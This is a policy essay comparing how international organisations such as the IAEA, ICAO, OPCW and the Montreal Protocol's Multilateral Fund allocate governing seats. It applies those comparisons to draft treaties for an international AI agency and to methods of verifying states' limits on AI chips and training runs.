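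At every election to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) from 1977 to 2001, the same ten countries were the only candidates for the ten seats reserved for states of chief importance in air transport. In 2004 the ICAO Assembly increased the number of these seats to eleven, and China moved up from the second category without displacing anyone. The IAEA had made room for China in much the same way twenty years earlier, but it had to amend its Statute to do so.

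Elections evidently do not guarantee turnover. Elected seats can be as permanent as designated ones if the leading states stand unopposed and other governments accept this. But unlike with designated seats, those governments can stop accepting it without having to declare that a leading state is no longer important.

ICAO has also found it easier than the IAEA to enlarge its governing body. Its Assembly voted in 2016 to add four seats to the Council, and the amendment took effect in June 2026, once 128 states had ratified it. The IAEA's 1999 amendment has still not taken effect. ICAO's amendment changed only the total number of seats, so governments did not first have to agree on which region every member belonged to, as they do for the IAEA's.

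### Chemical weapons: industry within each region

The OPCW verifies compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. Its Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the seats among regions, and some of each region's seats go "as a rule" to the states in that region with the most significant chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
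|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, by rotation | 1 | None |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The regional groups choose their candidates using internationally published data, but they must also consider "other regional factors". The full conference then elects the Council. Industry matters because chemical plants can make precursors for weapons, so states with large industries have more facilities to open to inspectors.

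Only parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention belong to the OPCW, so every state competing for a seat on its Executive Council has already renounced chemical weapons. The IAEA, by contrast, gives designated seats to states with nuclear weapons and has given them to states outside the NPT. At the OPCW, industrial capability helps decide which parties serve on the Council, but the convention gives a state no additional claim to a seat for having destroyed an arsenal or for never having built one.

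The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions. If a region passes over its largest chemical producer, or the conference rejects that country, another country can take the seat without anyone claiming that its industry is larger.

### Russia's defeats since 2022

Russia had long held seats on the ICAO Council and the OPCW Executive Council, but it lost both after the invasion of Ukraine. It had been one of ICAO's eleven states of chief importance and an obvious candidate for Eastern Europe's industry seat at the OPCW.

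| Election | Body | Russia's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2022 | ICAO | 80 votes, six too few |
| 2023 | OPCW | 65 votes, one too few; Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine won |
| 2024 | OPCW | Not elected |
| 27 September 2025 | ICAO | Six votes too few |
| 26 November 2025 | OPCW | 51 votes; Slovenia won 122, Slovakia 107 and Ukraine 99 |
| 20 November 2026 | ICAO | Did not stand |
| 24 November 2026 | OPCW | 46 votes; Poland won 117 and Estonia 111 |

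The OPCW figures for Russia come from TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, and the winners' 2025 totals come from Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Russia has not returned to either council, and its support at the OPCW has fallen since 2023.

Russia twice failed to win a seat on the ICAO Council because too few states voted for it, not because a rival beat it. Each time, the seat stayed empty after the first part of the election, and the Assembly moved it to the regional category. In November 2026 the Assembly elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the four new seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*.

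Ukraine argued that Russia had broken the rules that ICAO and the OPCW exist to uphold. UNN's *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure* reports that at ICAO, Ukraine cited aircraft flying without valid airworthiness certificates and interference with navigation systems. At the OPCW, Ukraine's foreign minister said that a state using banned chemicals as weapons could not oversee the ban (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*). Russia denies using chemical weapons.

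Other governments did not have to give reasons, so it is hard to know how much these arguments mattered. The timing suggests that the invasion mattered more, since Russia stayed on the OPCW's Council for six years after Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. An open vote lets governments punish a state for its conduct, but that conduct may have little to do with the treaty.

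Russia's diplomats called the defeats bloc politics. One complained that any OPCW member could now force a vote to reject a regional nominee it disliked, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*. The concern is reasonable because a region's choice means less if the whole membership can overrule it, but the convention has always given the final decision to the conference.

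Russia's ambassador also said that countries with shared military commitments now held more than a third of the Council (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). The Council needs two thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance, so 14 of the 41 can block a decision. Western governments defended their own "blocking third" at the IAEA in the 1980s.

Russia remained bound by all its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention after losing its seat on the Executive Council. A party to the convention cannot be deprived of its membership in the organisation, and inspections do not depend on who sits on the Council. This makes it less risky to vote a state off the Council, though a government that resents the result can still obstruct inspectors or withdraw from the treaty. There is no sign that the election defeats have changed Russia's behaviour.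 At the IAEA, by contrast, Russia has kept its designated seat.

### Seats for funders and suppliers of troops

The UN Peacebuilding Commission advises on how to keep countries from returning to war. The General Assembly and the Security Council created it in December 2005 with matching resolutions, which give its main committee 31 members. Five seats are for leading financial contributors to the UN and five for leading suppliers of soldiers and police to UN missions. The Security Council and the Economic and Social Council choose seven members each, and the General Assembly elects the last seven.

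The Secretary-General lists the ten largest contributors in each category, based on three-year averages. The ten states on each list then choose five from among themselves, taking account of the size of their contributions. Terms last two years and are renewable. A state can hold a seat in only one category at a time, so a permanent member of the Security Council does not also take one of the funders' seats.

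In 2006 the first funders' seats went to Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway. Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Nigeria and Pakistan took the seats for suppliers of troops and police. Because the lists were separate, poorer states could earn a seat without matching richer states' payments, and the UN did not have to weigh money against personnel. The IAEA's drafters had faced a similar problem and could not decide how to compare mined uranium with enriched uranium.

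Contribution seats are also easier to lose than the ILO's seats, since a government that cuts its payments or withdraws its soldiers can drop off the list within a few years. Politics can influence which of the top ten contributors get seats, but only states whose contributions rank in the top ten are eligible.

The seats probably do little to increase contributions. Governments have stronger reasons to send peacekeepers, including UN reimbursements and regional security. The commission also works by consensus and can only advise, so a place on it is worth much less than a vote on the IAEA Board. Its test credits states for what they supply, and a state that refrains from building a weapon supplies nothing the Secretary-General could count.

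### The Multilateral Fund and its double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. China and India used little of these chemicals per person but could have expanded production enormously, and neither would join without help paying for alternatives. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

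The fund's Executive Committee has 14 members, seven from developing countries that qualify under Article 5 of the protocol and seven from the other parties. To qualify when the limits first applied, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Countries that qualified had ten extra years to meet the protocol's original limits. Each group chooses its own members, and the meeting of all parties endorses them.

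The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs a double majority, meaning two thirds of the members present and voting as well as a majority within each group.

When all 14 members vote, a two-thirds majority is ten votes. A proposal supported by all seven developed countries and three developing countries would get ten votes but fail, because three is not a majority of the seven developing countries. With six votes from one group and four from the other, it would pass. Any four members of the same group can therefore block a decision, while opponents spread across both groups need five.

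When both groups have equal numbers on the committee, the second test changes the result only in that seven-to-three case. It matters much more in the meeting of all parties, which decides on the fund's overall budget under a similar rule. About three quarters of the parties are developing countries, so they could reach two thirds without any donor's vote. The double majority stops them from deciding by themselves how much donors pay. Equal seats on the committee stop donors from controlling the money the way they do in bodies that weight votes by contributions.

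In practice the committee has worked by consensus, so the voting rule matters mainly because a vote is possible. Each group knows it cannot outvote the other, which gives both a reason to keep negotiating.

The seats were part of what developing countries received for agreeing to limit CFCs, at least for states like China and India that could have built large CFC industries. But many developing countries could not have done so, and the committee does not distinguish between the two groups. A country also does not have to cut its use faster than the protocol requires to be eligible. The money probably did more than the seats to bring states in, although equal control made the promise of money more credible. The benefits are not entirely unconditional, because the protocol's non-compliance procedure allows the parties to suspend a state's privileges, including those under the fund.

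### Which design comes closest to rewarding restraint?

| Body | What earns a reserved seat | Who decides | How a state can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Nuclear technology, worldwide or within an area | The outgoing Board | The Board designates another state |
| ILO Governing Body | Size of the economy | The Governing Body, after an impartial committee; the conference hears appeals | Other economies overtake it |
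| ICAO Council | Importance in air transport, or contribution to air navigation facilities | All members, by secret ballot | It fails to win a majority |
| OPCW Executive Council | Size of the chemical industry within a region | The regional group, then all members | The group or the conference prefers another state |
| UN Peacebuilding Commission | Money, or soldiers and police | The ten largest contributors in each category | Its contributions fall, or the other contributors choose someone else |
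| Multilateral Fund Executive Committee | Membership of the developing or developed group of parties | Each group, with the endorsement of all parties | Its group chooses another member |

The Multilateral Fund comes closest because it gives states that accept limits a larger share of control than their contributions or industrial strength would have earned them, and its double-majority rule stops richer parties from overriding them. The OPCW comes second because it admits only states that have renounced chemical weapons, but its reserved seats favour states with the largest chemical industries.

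Even the fund rewards a group, so a developing country that could have built a CFC industry but chose not to has no better claim to a seat than one that never had the option. Switzerland's seat at the ILO comes closest to being a reward for one state's own record, but Switzerland held it for three years before the League Council gave it to a larger economy.

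## Who would sit on the board of an international AI agency, according to existing proposals?

By late 2026 no agency existed to verify limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems and the large-scale computing used to train them. Governments discussed AI for much of that year, but mainly testing, accidents and access to the technology. Three recent drafts are more specific about who would govern. One gives all the votes to the United States and China, another has a council of 15 elected partly by region, and the third weights countries' votes by their shares in a joint project.

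### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The UN has two new forums for AI. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which informs governments but has no authority over them. In a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

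The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva a few days later and gave every government "an equal seat", according to the UN's announcement, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Representatives of 170 countries took part, and the next session is due in New York in 2027 (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). The Geneva meeting ended with a call for an inclusive system of governance but did not create one. A seat there gives a government much less power than a vote on the IAEA Board, which can report a state to the Security Council.

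In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An agency that only verified limits on AI might therefore have little appeal for many of the states it needed as members. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by promoting nuclear technology as well as inspecting it.

China has set up its own organisation outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). WAICO aims to promote cooperation and make AI safe, fair and beneficial (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026).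 These broad aims do not commit members to let inspectors into their data centres. News coverage of the signing left out how WAICO's members would vote.

The United States and China also agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They had already agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

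Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more modest and says Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December. Talks between two governments don't require a board, so they could make progress without settling who would govern an agency.

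Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation on 23 September. Amodei, who was more specific, wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, a way for states to verify each other's commitments, and notice of serious incidents, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Each would require someone to judge whether a state had complied, but the list does not specify who.

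At the same meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body. France wanted an international framework, China wanted stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). In Shenzhen two months later, Trump again rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). All three drafts reserve a place for the United States, although its government says it does not want such an agency.

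### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), its researchers drafted a treaty to prevent this. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval, and inspectors would monitor every large cluster of AI chips.

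An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would approve inspections, appoint the Director-General and adopt the budget, which its members would pay for. Decisions would require consensus, so either country could block a change, and each member could also veto decisions by the agency's technical staff. The Director-General could tighten some limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval.

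The draft has no equivalent of the IAEA's General Conference. Other parties would accept the same limits and inspections as the two leading powers but would have no vote. The council could invite some of them to join its debates.

The council could expand, but the draft sets no maximum size, timetable or test for new members. Scher and colleagues expect it might add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", and they leave the choice to negotiation. A new member might still have less power than the first two. When a training run needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to give it in writing, and the draft gives no other country's inspectors that power.

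According to the notes to the draft, the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's. It only slightly resembles the IAEA Board, which is far larger and gives no member a veto. If the consensus rule covers challenge inspections, which follow up a suspicion of cheating, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own facilities. The draft partly compensates by protecting each country's right to gather its own intelligence on the other. Smaller states, most of which have no comparable intelligence services, would have to trust what the two countries told them.

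### Fifteen seats and a conference

A second draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations as the first and much of the same inspection system, but its governing body is very different, so the technical plan evidently does not determine who has to be on the board.

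This treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15. Five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A conference of all parties, each with one vote, would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread fairly among regions. The draft leaves the number of seats for each region to an annex. The conference would also set overall policy and adopt the budget.

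No council member would have a veto. If all 15 members voted, eight could approve a challenge inspection and ten could appoint or dismiss the Director-General. The ten elected members could therefore do either over the objections of all five permanent members. Ten members would also make a quorum, so the five could not block a meeting by staying away.

States without frontier AI would have far more power under this plan than under the council of two. That is also the plan's main political weakness, because countries that might have no data centres of their own could vote to send inspectors into those of the United States. The United States has objected to much weaker bodies.

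The five reserved seats are assigned by great-power status, as the Soviet Union once proposed for the IAEA Board. This avoids any argument about which states are advanced in AI, but it gives Russia a seat while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips, would have to stand for election. The article on the council has no procedure for removing any of the five.

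### Votes by shareholding

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, bases its proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Members voted in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some of the Europeans. The founders also promised to renegotiate, and new agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

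That history left the membership and voting shares of an AI project to later work, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes both. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It would also enforce limits, since its members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. Votes would be allocated according to shares of equity.

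| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea | 15% together |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% together |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% together |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 per cent, so if they all agreed, the other shareholders, with 33 per cent, could not block them. Those shareholders would have even less voting power if companies bought some of the shares, because companies would not get votes. The plain-English treaty attached to the plan drops the separate requirement for the founders' agreement, which would leave the allies with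 less protection against the United States.

Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board, so the number of seats is not fixed. Forethought does not say how the eight smaller founders would split their 15 per cent, and one with a very small share might not qualify. Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could still buy in.

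The 10 per cent is set aside for states that accept limits without joining the project. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission and had not attacked members, for example by hacking them. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that lost good standing would lose these benefits and be shut out of trade in AI.

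Half of the 10 per cent would go to these countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get less than 0.03 per cent from the equal half. Even India would have only about 1 per cent in total. It is unclear whether these shares would carry votes, because the plan makes votes proportional to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

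The test for good standing also does little to identify countries that have shown restraint. Its limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the two MIRI drafts, and most countries could not reach it. A country with no advanced chips would qualify as easily as one that had shut down a frontier programme.

Forethought published the plan as unfinished work and expected many details to be wrong. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the institute's agreement as an example. Gaps in the drafts therefore do not necessarily mean that the drafters had no view.

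### What earns a state power

| Proposal | Seats | Who gets them | Voting rule | States without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 2 at first | The United States and China; no test for later members | Consensus | Bound by the rules, no vote |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 15 | Five permanent members of the Security Council, ten elected with regional balance | Simple majority for most decisions | Can win elected seats and vote in the conference |
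| Forethought | Not fixed | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | Weighted by equity; two thirds for major decisions | Can buy shares; 10% for those in good standing, perhaps without votes |

Computing capacity matters most in the two-member council, since the United States and China hold its seats because they lead in AI. But the draft sets no formula for allocating seats, so a country that overtook China would not automatically gain one, and China would keep its seat if it fell behind.

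The Intelsat plan first assigns the founders their voting shares, and they then pay in proportion to those shares. The United States gets a majority because Forethought thinks it would not join otherwise.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are among the founders because of their role in making chips. They resemble the uranium producers that negotiated the IAEA Statute. Taiwan has a place in neither plan, although it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues would have it remain outside and declare itself bound by the rules, while Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

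Population affects only 5 per cent of the equity in one plan. Equal sovereignty matters most in the book's treaty, whose conference gives each party one vote. Both MIRI drafts require every party to accept the limits, much as the OPCW admits only states that have renounced chemical weapons. But a state gains no extra votes by doing more than the treaty demands. Under all three proposals, a state that could build frontier AI but chose not to would have no better claim to a seat than a state that was never able to build it.

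### The fear of a lasting division

At the conference that followed WAICO's signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). When the UN announced the Geneva dialogue, it complained that countries with advanced AI sectors had shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had the least say. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". India raised a similar objection in 1956, fearing that a few industrial countries would dominate the IAEA Board.

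These complaints are partly about access to the technology and partly about control over the rules, and a government can care about one without the other. Xi's warning was about access. China would have half the votes on a two-member council, so it could support one and still present itself as the champion of developing countries, although all of WAICO's other founders would start outside the council.

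Forethought calls the group of nine founders in its own plan "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision.

Giving every state a seat would make agreement difficult. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, was asked in July how the UN could give developing countries real power over AI instead of "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). An agency that had to update its limits within weeks could not work if all its members had to agree.

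Scher and colleagues argue for putting the leading powers first, on the grounds that no agreement could work unless both the United States and China joined. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither country would be likely to accept limits that others could change without its consent. This is a good argument for giving both countries seats, and perhaps vetoes, but it does not explain why other countries should have no vote.

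Scher and colleagues' own estimates suggest that other countries have some bargaining power. They think a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold for only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The two powers would therefore need other governments to report their chips, admit inspectors and restrain their own companies. Scher and colleagues expect security and access to AI to persuade most of these governments, and sanctions to be used on some of the rest. That might be enough, but a government that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to enforce them vigorously. The Netherlands held back voluntary contributions from the early IAEA for a similar reason.

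Intelsat offers some hope that an unequal start need not last. The United States gave up its majority within a decade because the first agreements required new negotiations. Forethought's plan would similarly require permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But the United States needed other countries to build or host the ground stations for its satellites, and a country that controlled AGI might need other countries much less by the time the talks began. To guard against this, the plan would give every founder the means to shut down the project's data centres. Other countries would not have this power and would have to rely on the founders to insist on a fairer deal for them.

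## How could an AI agency's board allocate seats to reward restraint?

To reward restraint, a board has to distinguish states that could train frontier AI models but choose not to from states that lack the means. Neither group trains such models, so the agency would need evidence that a state had the means and did not use them.

Ability is much easier to establish than restraint. Harack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but cannot demonstrate that no secret project exists. A large stock of AI chips is good evidence that a state could have trained a frontier model, but it also gives the state more capacity to train one in secret.

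### What an agency could measure

The most useful measure is probably the number of AI chips in a country. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to count them. MIRI compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties. Since the supply of chips is finite, every chip that inspectors find leaves fewer for a secret project. If suppliers' records show that a country received 500,000 chips and inspectors count 480,000, at most 20,000 can be elsewhere, unless the country has smuggled in more or made its own.

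Only a handful of companies make the world's advanced AI chips, which makes this kind of accounting easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using suppliers' records, satellite images and inspections to search for hidden sites.

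If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the agency would have to decide whether to count the chips there towards the United States or the host country. Counting them by location is more practical, because the host government can admit inspectors and order the site to shut down.

A chip count does not show how the chips are being used, since the same ones can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Electricity use can help distinguish the two, because thousands of chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control that looks for this rhythm. It detected nearly all undisguised training runs. With a full day of readings,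 it also detected most runs that used the best disguise they found, which required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. They have not yet tested the method at a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false detections.

Meters also work only at sites the agency knows about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts and conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size is harder to spot because it uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a government could also split a large training run among several small sites.

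How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit on training runs. Existing proposals would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. This table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming every chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

| Chips at the hidden site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
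|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable, unless the state hides it deliberately | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 290 days |

An agency could therefore check the looser limit much more reliably, and more easily tell which states could break it. Eighty chips could perform 10²⁴ calculations in a year, so almost any country could claim to be holding back under the stricter limit. Reaching 10²⁷ in a year would take about 80,000 chips, which far fewer countries have. But a limit that is easy to check may be too loose to be safe, especially as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing.

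A government might also ask for credit for training runs it had cancelled. This would be the weakest evidence of restraint, because a government can easily announce a plan it never meant to carry out, and companies cancel projects for commercial reasons. The agency would do better to compare how much training a state's chips could support with how much its limit allows.

The board could also judge capability by the chips a state had in a fixed year before negotiations began, so that later purchases wouldn't strengthen its claim. This baseline would still give no credit to a country that could have afforded a million chips but chose to buy none. That country may have shown more restraint than any other, but a chip count can't distinguish restraint from a lack of money or interest.

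### How much of this is ready?

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how much computing power a state has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training models and how much to running them. More ambitious methods, such as chips that record their own use and cryptographic proofs that a training run followed the rules, are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither method is yet good enough to support an international agreement.

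Engineers are still testing verification equipment on a small scale. Amodo's pilot, described in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), runs on one rack of chips. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese specialists, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available methods "vary in maturity". Harack and colleagues think a robust system is possible within a few years if the main governments commit to it. The current AI dialogue between the United States and China has no verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). An agency founded soon would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and power meters, and it should give credit only for limits it can check with them.

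Better equipment would not settle how much doubt an AI agency should accept about a state's restraint. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. An AI agency would face the same kind of dispute whenever a seat depended on its findings, so it should fix the standard of evidence before anyone applies for a seat. Otherwise, a state's rivals could always call its evidence insufficient.

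Daley also warns that training is only a temporary proxy for capability. Some models become more capable when they use more computing to answer each question, without any new training run. A state could therefore stay within a training limit and still get much more powerful AI.

### Four ways to fill the reserved seats

The rules in this example do not come from any draft treaty, and the states are invented. Suppose an AI agency has a board of 20 seats. A conference of all member states fills 16 by election, and the other four are reserved. As at the IAEA, a state can join the agency without accepting limits. States that accept limits may use no more than 100,000 chips in one training run, and some have agreed to use fewer.

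| State | AI chips | Most chips it may use in one training run | Experts lent to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6,000,000 | No limit | 40 |
| Birch | 3,000,000 | No limit | 10 |
| Cedar | 900,000 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Dogwood | 500,000 | 50,000 | 30 |
| Elm | 300,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Fir | 1,000 | 0 | 35 |

#### Seats by capability

Under a pure capability rule, the reserved seats go to the four states with the most chips: Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. This resembles the IAEA's rule, except that the AI agency would publish a count of each state's chips. Publishing the count would make it harder for a majority to remove a state for unrelated reasons, as the IAEA Board did to South Africa in 1977.

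Unfortunately, this rule rewards states for building. Elm could take Dogwood's seat by adding just over 200,000 chips, and Dogwood would then have a reason to buy more too.

Weighting votes by chips would make this worse. The International Monetary Fund bases votes largely on financial quotas, and half the weight in the formula that guides those quotas goes to the size of a country's economy, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025). The fund also gives every member the same number of basic votes, which helps small countries a little. If an AI agency weighted votes by chips alone, Alder would have 56 per cent of the six states' votes, and every state could gain more by expanding.

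#### Seats by capability, for states under limits

The agency could keep the capability ranking but admit only states subject to verified limits. Alder and Birch would then be ineligible, and the seats would go to Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir. Either leader could claim a seat at once by accepting the common limit.

Fir's seat is an obvious flaw. Fir has 1,000 chips and has given up nothing, but it is the fourth most capable state under limits because only four states have accepted any. The agency could solve this by requiring a state to have had at least 200,000 chips in the baseline year, twice the number the common limit allows in one training run. If too few states qualified, the conference would fill the remaining reserved seats by election.

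The leaders would probably refuse to join on these terms, and that problem is harder to solve. Alder would have to accept a limit in return for one vote in 20, and the other 19 members could then tighten it. Daley notes that a state that expects a lasting advantage from AI has little reason to accept even monitoring. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the United States and China the only two votes on their council, at least at first.

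#### A separate class for restraint

A third option is to divide the reserved seats into two classes. Two seats go to the capable states that accept the lowest limits, Elm and Dogwood. A state needs enough chips to be eligible for these seats, but having more does not improve its rank. The other two seats go to the remaining states with the most chips, Alder and Birch, whether or not they have accepted limits.

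A state could build up its capacity in order to be rewarded for limiting it. This has happened with payments for cutting pollution. Under a UN scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less of the gas in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The credits had probably given them a reason to produce more.

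A baseline year prevents this at first, because Fir could not qualify by buying chips after the treaty was signed. But the baseline would eventually go out of date, and a state that became capable later could never earn a restraint seat. The agency could instead use each state's average stock over the previous ten years. If Fir bought a million chips in the final year, its average would be about 100,000, half of what it needed. Fir would qualify if it kept them for a second year, so the average only delays this tactic.

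A state might build a large stock of chips for commercial reasons and then claim credit for accepting a limit it never expected to reach. This is more likely than a state buying chips just to get a seat, since few governments would spend tens of billions of dollars for that purpose. The agency could reduce the risk by giving restraint seats only to states whose limits are far below what their chips could do.

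#### Seats for contributions to verification

The agency could also give the reserved seats to the states that lend it the most inspectors and engineers: Cedar, Elm, Alder and Fir. The UN Peacebuilding Commission similarly reserves seats for states that supply money or troops. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, provides for an Executive Council of 51 members. Each region would have to fill at least a third of its seats by criteria that include nuclear capability, monitoring stations, monitoring expertise and budget contributions.

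Under this rule, Fir can earn a seat even though it has hardly any chips. Its experts give the agency the staff it needs and make it easier to verify other states' restraint, so Fir does not have to pretend that it gave anything up.

But Alder gets a seat for lending experts while remaining free to train models of any size, so the seat does not reward restraint. It might also lend experts partly to learn about its rivals' data centres, since inspectors can pick up military and commercial secrets.

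The rule also creates a new way to remove a state for political reasons, because a majority could refuse its experts and then say it had not contributed enough. To prevent this, the agency's staff could publish the qualifications they require and accept any expert who meets them, up to a fixed number per country.

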